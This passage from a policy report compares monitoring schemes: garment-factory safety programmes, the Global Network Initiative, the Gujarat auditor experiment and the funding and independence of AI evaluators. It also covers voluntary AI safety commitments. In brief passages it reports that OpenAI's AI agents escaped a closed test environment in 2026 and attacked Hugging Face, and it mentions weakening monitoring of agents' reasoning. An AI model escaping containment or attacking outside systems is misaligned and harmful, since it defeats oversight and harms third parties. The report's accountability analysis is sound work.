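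The reforms may also have reduced employment. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates how Bangladesh's garment industry would have developed without the disaster and the activism that followed, again using a constructed comparison group. The country had 33.3% fewer garment factories than estimated by 2016, and 28.3% fewer garment workers by 2017. Some of the missing factories may have been extremely dangerous, and the reforms were partly meant to close such places, but workers who lost their jobs gained nothing from safer buildings and may have ended up somewhere worse.

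These estimates combine the effects of both brand agreements, so they don't isolate the effect of the Accord. Anything else that hit Bangladesh's garment industry after 2013, but not the comparison group, is also counted as an effect of the disaster. The direction of the effect is plausible, since repairs cost money and buyers were avoiding small factories, but I would not rely on the exact percentages.

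### What happened when inspectors published names

The ILO is a multilateral body in Keohane's sense, but in Better Work it examines private businesses. The programme follows the model of an earlier ILO project, Better Factories Cambodia, whose monitors visit garment factories and check them against Cambodian labour law and international standards.

The Cambodian project is useful evidence because its publicity rules changed twice while inspections continued. At first it published each factory's results by name. It stopped in 2006 and resumed in 2013, as a Harvard Business School summary for managers recounts. Labour groups called the years without named results a "glaring step backward", according to the Phnom Penh Post's *Report urges Better Factories to do more*.

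Ang, Brown and colleagues found in *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance* that factories kept improving after 2006, but more slowly. Even factories without a buyer who cared about its reputation did not fall back to where they had started. So publicity wasn't the only reason factories maintained their standards. Some changes may have been cheap to keep.

*Lights On* (Robertson 2020) studied the return of public reporting on factories. Compliance in 21 critical areas, which cover workers' fundamental rights, rose relative to comparison groups that the policy should have affected less. This design accounts for anything that improved all working conditions at once, such as a general rise in buyers' expectations. It could still overstate the benefit if managers moved money and attention from unpublished areas to published ones. Naming factories also gives managers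 a stronger reason to hide problems from inspectors, and a hidden violation looks the same in the data as a fixed one.

Publicity didn't improve the worst factories more than the others, perhaps because their customers didn't read the reports. This is disappointing, since those factories had the most to fix and the most embarrassing records.

Better Work describes a factory in Phnom Penh that inspectors had assessed thirteen times in more than ten years. In 2013, with publication approaching, the factory fixed 38 of 47 long-standing violations. The programme chose this case to promote its own policy, so we can't infer from it what a typical factory did, but it shows that this factory could have fixed most of its problems years earlier. According to Hollweg, Better Work announced in 2015 that it would also name factories in Vietnam and publish their records on certain critical issues.

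### A verdict without the evidence

Technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics launched the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008. Its member companies promise to protect users when a government demands user data or the removal of content. Every two or three years, an outside assessor examines how well each company has kept this promise.

The rules are in the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024). An assessment goes roughly as follows:

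1. The company picks an assessor from those that GNI has accredited, and negotiates the fee.
2. The assessor reviews the company's policies and, typically, eight cases. GNI's other members can suggest cases, but the company and the assessor agree the final list. The assessor has to explain any suggestion they turned down.
3. The company may write the first draft of most answers, which the assessor then verifies through documents and interviews.
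4. The company reviews the report twice and can remove confidential information.
5. A task force of GNI members reads the report online, without being able to download or print it, and questions the company and the assessor. It makes a first decision, which needs two-thirds of its votes and at least half the votes in each group of members.
6. GNI's board makes the final decision.

The members therefore make the finding, based on the assessor's evidence. GNI's template gives companies six of the twelve votes on the task force. The company under assessment can't vote, but the other companies know that they will be assessed too. GNI bars assessors from taking a job with the company for a year after the assessment, but the company still chooses and pays its assessor, which limits the assessor's independence. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found that auditors reported more honestly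 when the factories they audited didn't choose or pay them.

Assessors may see internal documents and interview staff, but a company can withhold material that is legally barred from disclosure, covered by attorney-client privilege or, in the company's view, a trade secret. Assessors must say whether they saw enough to make their assessment. Privilege limited what assessors could see in the first round, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014).

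The Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023) reports that the 2021/22 round covered 11 companies, 88 cases and 114 interviews. Outside members had suggested 68 of the cases, or similar ones, which makes it harder for companies to show only their best work. However, the cases are not a representative sample. GNI also decides only whether a company is making a "good faith effort" to follow GNI's principles and is getting better at it, not whether the company handled any particular case well.

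Every company has passed in each round whose results are listed here:

| Round | Companies assessed | Favourable findings |
|---|---|---|
| First (2013/14) | 3 | 3 |
| Second (2015/16) | 5 | 5 |
| Fourth (2021/22) | 11 | 11 |

Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* reports the first result, and the Global Network Initiative (GNI) announced the others, the latest in *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments*. Nineteen passes in a row don't prove that the assessments are meaningless. If GNI failed one company in ten, such a run would still happen about one time in seven, and companies that volunteer for scrutiny may well be better than average. But knowing that a company has passed doesn't help a reader tell it apart from other members.

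The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has also become more careful about what it says a pass means. In 2016 it called the five companies "compliant". Under its current rules, companies should avoid the words "compliance" and "pass" when they announce a result. Its *Assessment FAQ* says that nobody could check whether a large company acts properly on each of the thousands of government requests it gets every year. That is fair, but an assessor could estimate how often the company does so by checking a random sample.

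Two members left over these problems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, resigned after Edward Snowden's leaks about secret government surveillance because it no longer believed that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover what governments had secretly made companies do. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights complained in *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016) that the board had "retreated from this fundamental commitment" to examine compliance, and that GNI was trying to do its work on well under $1 million a year. EFF's objection is harder to fix, because a bigger budget would pay for more assessors, but they still couldn't report what the law forbids a company to tell them.

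Ranking Digital Rights scores companies on more than 300 aspects of their policies and publishes the ranking, which lets outsiders compare them. In 2025 it found that the biggest technology platforms were stagnating on human rights and in some cases becoming less open. This doesn't contradict GNI's finding, because GNI judged effort in an earlier period and has some different members.

GNI may still do some good in private. Companies have to follow up on its recommendations, and human rights groups can question them about cases that would otherwise stay secret. If Chayes and Chayes are right that parties mostly fall short because they are confused or lack know-how, such advice could help more than a penalty. GNI also has sanctions in reserve: a corrective plan, a special review of at least 120 days, and finally expulsion. But its assessments cover only its own members, so they can't show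 whether membership changed anything. A fifth round, covering fifteen companies, began in 2024. Aung (2025) explains in *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* that GNI staggered the round to spread out the work.

### Would the companies have changed anyway?

The deterrence condition, that detection matters only if getting caught has serious consequences, helps to explain these results. Certification made it more likely that someone would notice if a chemical company broke the code, but did little to increase the penalty. Publishing names in Cambodia made a bad result more damaging, while the inspections stayed much the same. The Accord increased both the chance of detection and the penalty, since engineers looked for hazards and a factory that ignored them could lose its customers.

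The garment schemes also had more precise standards. An engineer can check whether a fire door is missing, whereas "good faith" is a matter of opinion. The companies under inspection didn't control the consequences, while in Responsible Care and GNI the companies being monitored help to run the scheme. Nobody can say which of these differences mattered most, because there are only four cases and the better evidence all comes from clothing factories with powerful foreign customers.

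The comparison is weaker still because companies choose whether to join. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses adverse selection, in which the worst companies have the most to gain from joining. The companies that were already going to improve most may instead be more likely to join, which would make an ineffective scheme look successful. Suppose 40 of 100 companies will cut their pollution by 10% a year whether or not they join, and the other 60 by 2%. If 30 of the first group and 10 of the second join a scheme that has no effect, members will cut pollution by an average of 8% a year and non-members by 3.3%.

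Dirtier companies tended to join Responsible Care. Dirty companies generally improved faster the following year, perhaps because they had easier improvements left to make, so their joining should have made the scheme look more effective. King and Lenox adjusted for this and still found no benefit. They couldn't rule out that members reported their emissions more carefully than others and so looked dirtier than they were. The later study of emissions used instrumental variables, a method that is reliable only if researchers find something that affects whether a company joins but has no other effect on its pollution.

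This problem affects the Cambodian results less. The factories were already in the programme when the publicity rules changed, so differences in which factories chose to join can't explain why improvement slowed in 2006 and picked up in the critical areas after 2013. Closures could still distort the results, in Cambodia and even more in Bangladesh, because average safety rises when the most dangerous factories shut down, even if the remaining factories make no repairs.

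The pressures that lead companies to join a scheme can also change their behaviour directly, which makes the scheme's own effect hard to isolate. Brands accepted a binding contract in Bangladesh after 1,134 people had died making clothes for Western shops. They might never have signed without the pressure that followed, which might also have led them to pay for many of the repairs without a contract. The evidence for naming factories is therefore stronger than the evidence for binding contracts, even though the Bangladesh Accord's repairs are the more impressive achievement. The same problem will affect any judgement of the AI developers in the September 2026 accord, since they also chose to sign.

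## How can a monitor stay independent of those it checks?

A company that chooses its auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year will tend to get lenient reports. It doesn't have to ask for them, because companies leave strict auditors for lenient ones.

The deterrence condition applies to auditors too. Suppose an auditor keeps a contract worth 60 if it passes a client that deserves to fail, and loses 40 if someone exposes the false report. Lying is profitable unless the chance of exposure is at least 60 / (60 + 40), or 60%. If the client can't end the contract and can only offer a bribe of 10, a 20% chance of exposure is enough to deter the auditor.

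### Honest auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how factories got their auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 a court order had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the study hired and paid private audit firms, which visited three times a year. The scheme already had several safeguards that reformers often propose. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify any auditor who filed false reports.

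Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and some auditors would sell a report for 10,000. Measuring the pollution properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw left 240 under the old system and moved 233 to a new one, which differed in four ways:

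1. Assignment. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. Payment. A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Re-checks. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings.
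4. Pay for accuracy, in the second year only. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles in their smoke, but the colleges measured the same plants and found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

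The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't be due to better auditors signing up.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than those in the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cleaned up their waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, probably because honest reports changed behaviour mainly where a penalty was likely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a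 plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where the plant was only slightly over.

### Which change made the difference?

The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee or the re-checks, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There is some separate evidence on paying auditors for accuracy. When the bonuses began at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no such jump in the comparison group. But all the auditors in the new system became eligible at once, so something else that changed for them at that time could have contributed.

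Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, a flat fee doesn't stop them from picking a lenient one. If nobody re-checks the readings, a randomly assigned auditor can collect the fee and also take a bribe. Copying only one part may therefore not produce the same result.

Certification, rotation and the threat of being struck off applied to both groups, so the experiment can't measure what these safeguards add. They clearly weren't enough on their own. They may have begun to matter once re-checks could expose a false report, because an auditor could then lose a profitable licence.

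The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. The reform ran for only two years, and they warn that the re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Who pays AI evaluators

Pollution auditors have a legal limit and a standard way to measure against it, but AI evaluators have neither. Only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI, according to an estimate NPR quotes from Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom campaigns for outside verification of AI companies.

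Monitors have little bargaining power even when they take no fee. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

METR, a US non-profit that tests how dangerous AI models could be when acting on their own, has one of the strictest funding rules. It has taken no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Much of its income comes from foundations and individual donors, and a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. An undated post by its founder in *elizabethbarnes s quick takes* describes a looser policy that allowed donations from most lab employees up to half of METR's funding, so the rule has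 probably tightened.

METR gets free use of AI companies' models. It has disclosed that this free use and its work on unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". A developer can deny an evaluator access even if it has no control over the evaluator's pay.

Philanthropic funders can have their own ties to developers. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays, without checking it, a claim by Substack author Kevin Bass that METR's backers draw on a fortune that includes Anthropic shares. The donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, says that a foundation holds all the shares and that he doesn't personally benefit from them. Even if Bass is right about the money, this is a much looser tie than a fee from Anthropic, because Anthropic couldn't stop the grants if it disliked a report.

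Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, accepts donations from developers' staff. In 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from employees of Anthropic and 6% from employees of OpenAI, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. None came from the companies themselves, and Transluce has never charged for an evaluation, though its policy allows it to if it discloses the payment. It is now assessing OpenAI, and Anthropic's employees gave five times as much as OpenAI's, so any bias from the donations could run against OpenAI. Disclosing the figures lets readers take that possible bias into account, but it doesn't reduce Transluce's reliance on the donations.

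Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is also assessing OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, so Goodfire is closer to a supplier than to a third party.

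Commercial firms often have other business with the companies they check, as Accenture does with Anthropic. The standard warning is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Koivula and Tlaie recount that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, ignored signs of fraud while also earning millions from Enron in consulting fees. Nobody has shown that Accenture's other work has affected its judgement, but a firm in that position has other business to lose as well as the audit fee.

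### Colleagues, friends and future employers

Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR has its office in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and has disclosed that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

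Ties between monitors and developers are hard to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite having money, so a ban on hiring former developer employees would worsen the shortage. But those former employees may still own shares in the company they left, and Koivula and Tlaie say they usually can't sell them for some time. Other staff may hope to work for a developer later, at a much higher salary.

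Anthropic and OpenAI have started bringing evaluators into their offices. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, and Lilian Edwards, a law professor, on the risks. Chiodo expects evaluators to join the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Edwards calls the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents. Talking to staff therefore helps evaluators learn what is going on, but also makes them more sympathetic to those they check.

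### Who decides what the public reads

An honest, well-funded evaluator can still be unable to disclose what it found. Anthropic has given six METR employees access to its internal tools but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Edwards is sceptical and expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

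OpenAI has a similar rule for Apollo Research, an evaluator that has placed a team of six there for four months. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its report. Conversations with staff fall under a stricter rule. If an engineer tells Apollo that a colleague ignored an alarm, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but without other evidence it cannot reveal what the engineer said.

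OpenAI also approves each member of the assessment team in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The company told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research examine its records of the incident. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*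 (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

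OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' public letter described. OpenAI denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and says it remains committed to outside assessors.

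The two sides agree that information was the stated reason, but disagree about whether it was the real one and whether the researchers broke any rule. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and says it won't argue the case in public, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff have learned that a mistake in dealing with an evaluator could get them fired, so some will tell evaluators less.

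OpenAI's later terms for Apollo include a list of employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The list could protect employees by making clear who is allowed to talk, but it also lets the company choose the witnesses. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

### An auditor without a definition

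The September 2026 accord requires an independent external auditor or evaluator, but doesn't specify who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might even hire the firm that helped design the controls being assessed. Expertise is also a problem, since people who know how models behave may know little about auditing a company's controls, and accountants have the opposite weakness.

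ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says the assessments by Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire support its commitments under the accord. In thezvi's view, none of these four organizations checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The accord does not assign anyone to decide whether such assessments count.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so a rule requiring accredited auditors would probably bring her company business. That is a reason for caution about the remedies she favours, which include accreditation and minimum qualifications, but it doesn't affect her point about the missing definitions, which anyone can check by reading the accord. Other groups are competing to set the standard. The American accountants' institute, AICPA, has teamed up with AIUC, which certifies AI agents, to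 sell a combined assessment. The AEF-1 standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose chair works for Transluce. Chemical companies also wrote the code they had to follow, and it contained few requirements they could fail.

### What the remedies would fix

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Pooled levy on developers** | An auditor no longer loses its fee by failing a company | Companies may control the fund, or stop paying if it is voluntary |
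| **Random assignment** | Companies can't shop for a lenient auditor | Bribes, hopes of a later job, and a very small pool to draw from |
| **Accreditation** | Keeps out unqualified auditors and those with obvious conflicts | Qualified auditors who still want to please the client |
| **Rotation** | Long friendships and reliance on one client | The next auditor may be just as eager for work, and has to learn the company from scratch |
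| **Cooling-off period** | An auditor can't go straight to a job at the company | Friendships, shares already owned, and fewer people willing to be auditors |
| **Right to publish** | The company can't bury a finding | Lenient findings, and disputes about what is really secret |
| **Government funding** | Reliance on developers and their employees for money | A government may want its own country's companies to win |

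Koivula and Tlaie favour a pooled fund that would both choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each large company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10–50 million. Six such companies would provide $60–300 million a year. At the low end, that is less than METR alone is raising from donors. According to Protos, METR has announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, or about $142 million a year at that pace. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which should also reduce the antitrust risk of competitors pooling their money. But they want an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to get it started, and if contributions stayed voluntary, a company that disliked its assessment could leave the fund.

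Randomly assigning auditors would be harder in AI than it was in Gujarat. A biology specialist can't take over a study of whether models deceive their developers, so some assignments might have only two or three candidates. Developers would also have to let in people they hadn't chosen, so security vetting would be important and developers would have a plausible reason to object. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an auditor surely would at an AI company.

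Re-checks get less attention than any of these remedies. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests on the same saved version of a model. This would work for a test with a clear score, but less well for a judgement about whether a company's controls are adequate, because two honest experts might disagree and there is no correct answer to check them against. Paying evaluators for accuracy has the same limitation.

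OpenAI has begun to adopt one of the simpler remedies, listing conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A right to publish would be stronger if someone other than the developer decided which passages were too sensitive to publish. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. After the dismissals at OpenAI, employees who talk to assessors seem to need that protection at least as much.

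### When states pay

A multilateral monitor wouldn't need fees from the companies it checks, but it would need money from its member states, which can withhold it just as a client can. In the earlier example, an inspector visits 20 of 100 sites, and 5 of the 100 are in breach. If a state that pays a quarter of the budget leaves, the inspector can afford only 15 visits, and the chance of finding at least one breach falls from 68% to 56%. A state can therefore weaken the monitor without disputing its findings. Even the threat of leaving may make the monitor's director more careful about which findings to pursue.

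All six companies in the accord are American, so the United States, which would probably pay the most for the monitor, also has a lot to lose from a damaging finding. A monitor that lost US funding would struggle to replace it, whereas an audit firm that upsets one client can look for others. Powerful members can influence an international body's judgements. The International Monetary Fund, for example, was lenient with borrowers its powerful members favoured.

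Capping any one state's share of the budget would help. If no member paid more than 10%, losing the largest contributor would mean 2 fewer inspection visits instead of 5, and the chance of finding a breach would fall only to 64%. Budgets fixed for several years would give the monitor time to find other funding. But a low cap means smaller states have to pay more. Many of them have no frontier developers and may see little reason to contribute more.

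Governments could instead collect a levy from developers by law and pass it straight to the monitor. Developers couldn't stop paying when they disliked a finding, but governments could still withhold the money from the monitor.

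## What have AI developers promised, and how well have they kept it?

Even a fully independent monitor can only check what the parties have promised. AI developers have taken on six main sets of shared safety commitments since 2023:

| Commitment | Who joined | Most testable promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White House commitments** (2023) | 16 companies | Publish reports on what new models can do and how the company tested them | Nobody |
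| **Seoul commitments** (2024) | 20 companies, some of them Asian | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Nobody |
| **G7 Hiroshima reporting** (2025) | About 20 organisations in the first round | Answer a public questionnaire | Nobody |
| **EU Code of Practice** (2025) | Most leading Western developers, but not Meta | Report serious incidents within fixed deadlines | The EU's AI Office |
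| **September 2026 accord** | 6 US companies | Hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | An auditor each company picks |
| **Paris Call** (November 2026) | At least 6 states and 9 companies | Publish evaluation results in a standard format | Outside evaluators, "as appropriate" |

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed a year later. The companies promised to:

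- test their models for dangerous capabilities, with outside help
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect the weights of unreleased models
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on their models' abilities and limits
- study the risks to society
- work on problems such as climate change and cancer

It was unclear even which models these promises covered. The July version applied to models more powerful than any in the industry at the time, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leader could have had no obligations under it. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best one.

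The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. The US government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments. The commitments had no monitoring system, so outsiders had to work out from public documents whether the companies were complying.

### Scoring the 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to assess whether companies kept their promises. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording, and sets criteria for meeting each one. For example, a company "empowers" its trust and safety team if its documents identify the team and show that the team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

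Two of the researchers then separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, giving 1 if the company's public documents showed that it had met the indicator and 0 if they didn't. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. The whole team discussed any disagreements and settled the final score.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. That is not very high for yes-or-no questions, on which two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. A company can easily dispute a finding against it if two researchers disagree about a quarter of the time after reading the same promise and documents.

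The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored only 13%, though it also had much less time.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business already fitted the promises better. Signing early doesn't seem to have helped much in itself. The top six places went to July signatories that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, lower than most of the September group.

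Companies scored worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible because only five companies scored above zero and none scored above 67%.) They also scored poorly on reward schemes for reporting flaws, at 34%. They scored best on labelling AI-generated content, at 92%, but half of them made no models that produce sound or images and so had nothing to label. The other eight averaged 84%.

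### What a disclosure score misses

Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, not what they did. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing scores zero. It may have a good reason to keep quiet, since a detailed description of its security would help a thief.

Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for any constructive step, even if its other behaviour contradicted that step, so a hollow disclosure could earn a point. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

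The two errors can be large and may not cancel out. Suppose eight of ten companies restrict access to their weights, but only three of the eight say so. One of the other two publishes a strict policy and ignores it. Four companies get the point, so the score is 40%, although 80% actually comply.

The study is good evidence that the public couldn't tell whether companies had kept their commitments, but weaker evidence that the companies broke them. It also can't show that the commitments changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before 2023 and no comparison with companies that didn't sign. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies have good reason to advertise those anyway.

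Wang and colleagues recommend that companies make more precise promises, tailored to what each company does, and that each publish a report six months after signing. These reports would take little effort to produce, and companies could at least no longer excuse a failure to report by saying that nobody had asked.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* notes that the signatories included Chinese companies, although China's government did not join the pledges that other states made in Seoul.

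Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to explain what level of risk the company considered intolerable and how the company would stay below it. If a company couldn't stay below that level, it would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy a model at all. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, but no outside body had the job of checking.

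By the time of the French summit, the hosts had lost interest in the subject. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, companies presented their frameworks off-site, at events that participating organisations hastily arranged in hotels around Paris. METR, the non-profit evaluator, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had apparently not kept the clearest promise in the text. Some of the twelve had acted without being prompted by the Seoul summit. OpenAI says it published its framework after an earlier summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, in November 2023.

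In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. It calculated that a company that copied the best feature of every rival's framework would score only 52%. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers more broadly in its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI much smarter than people.

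Both groups want stricter rules for AI companies, so their criteria probably make the companies look worse than an industry body's would. SaferAI's scores also measure the quality of written policies, which is weak evidence of whether companies follow them.

### Promises that companies missed or changed

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 and published the first safety documentation for it about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK government's, examine its models. The commitments set no deadline for publishing test results, so both sides could claim to be right. A requirement to publish by the day of release, for example, would have settled the argument.

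Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and said the final version would follow within three months, but it took six. This is a rare case in which anyone could check whether a developer kept its promise just by comparing dates.

More often, companies have rewritten a promise before it could constrain them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

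In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that making such commitments alone made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy promises regular public reports on risk instead.

Both companies were describing the assurance problem. Their reasoning may well be sincere, but it also shows how little the Seoul commitments constrain them. Each company promised to have a framework with thresholds, but it can raise those thresholds whenever it likes. A monitor would therefore need to keep every dated version of a framework and check the company's conduct against the version in force at the time.

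Some failures don't clearly break any promise. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI staff raised security concerns that went unheeded, according to a *New York Times* investigation described in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In emails seen by the newspaper, executives asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. If that account is right, it was a serious lapse. But the 2023 commitments concern testing models and guarding weights, and contain nothing specific about stopping a model from escaping during a test.

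### Reporting to the OECD

In October 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers as part of the Hiroshima process. One of its eleven actions covers the security of model weights, as do the 2023 White House commitments. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire for companies on how they follow the code. About twenty organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several Japanese companies.

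The only testable promise here is to fill in the form. Companies describe their practices in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them. In Abbott's terms, this is assurance rather than verification. It is slightly more useful than a press release because all the companies have to answer the same questions and readers can easily spot blank or evasive answers, though not false ones.

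### What binds in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, as a recognised way of showing that they obey the law. Those who don't sign must show it in some other way.

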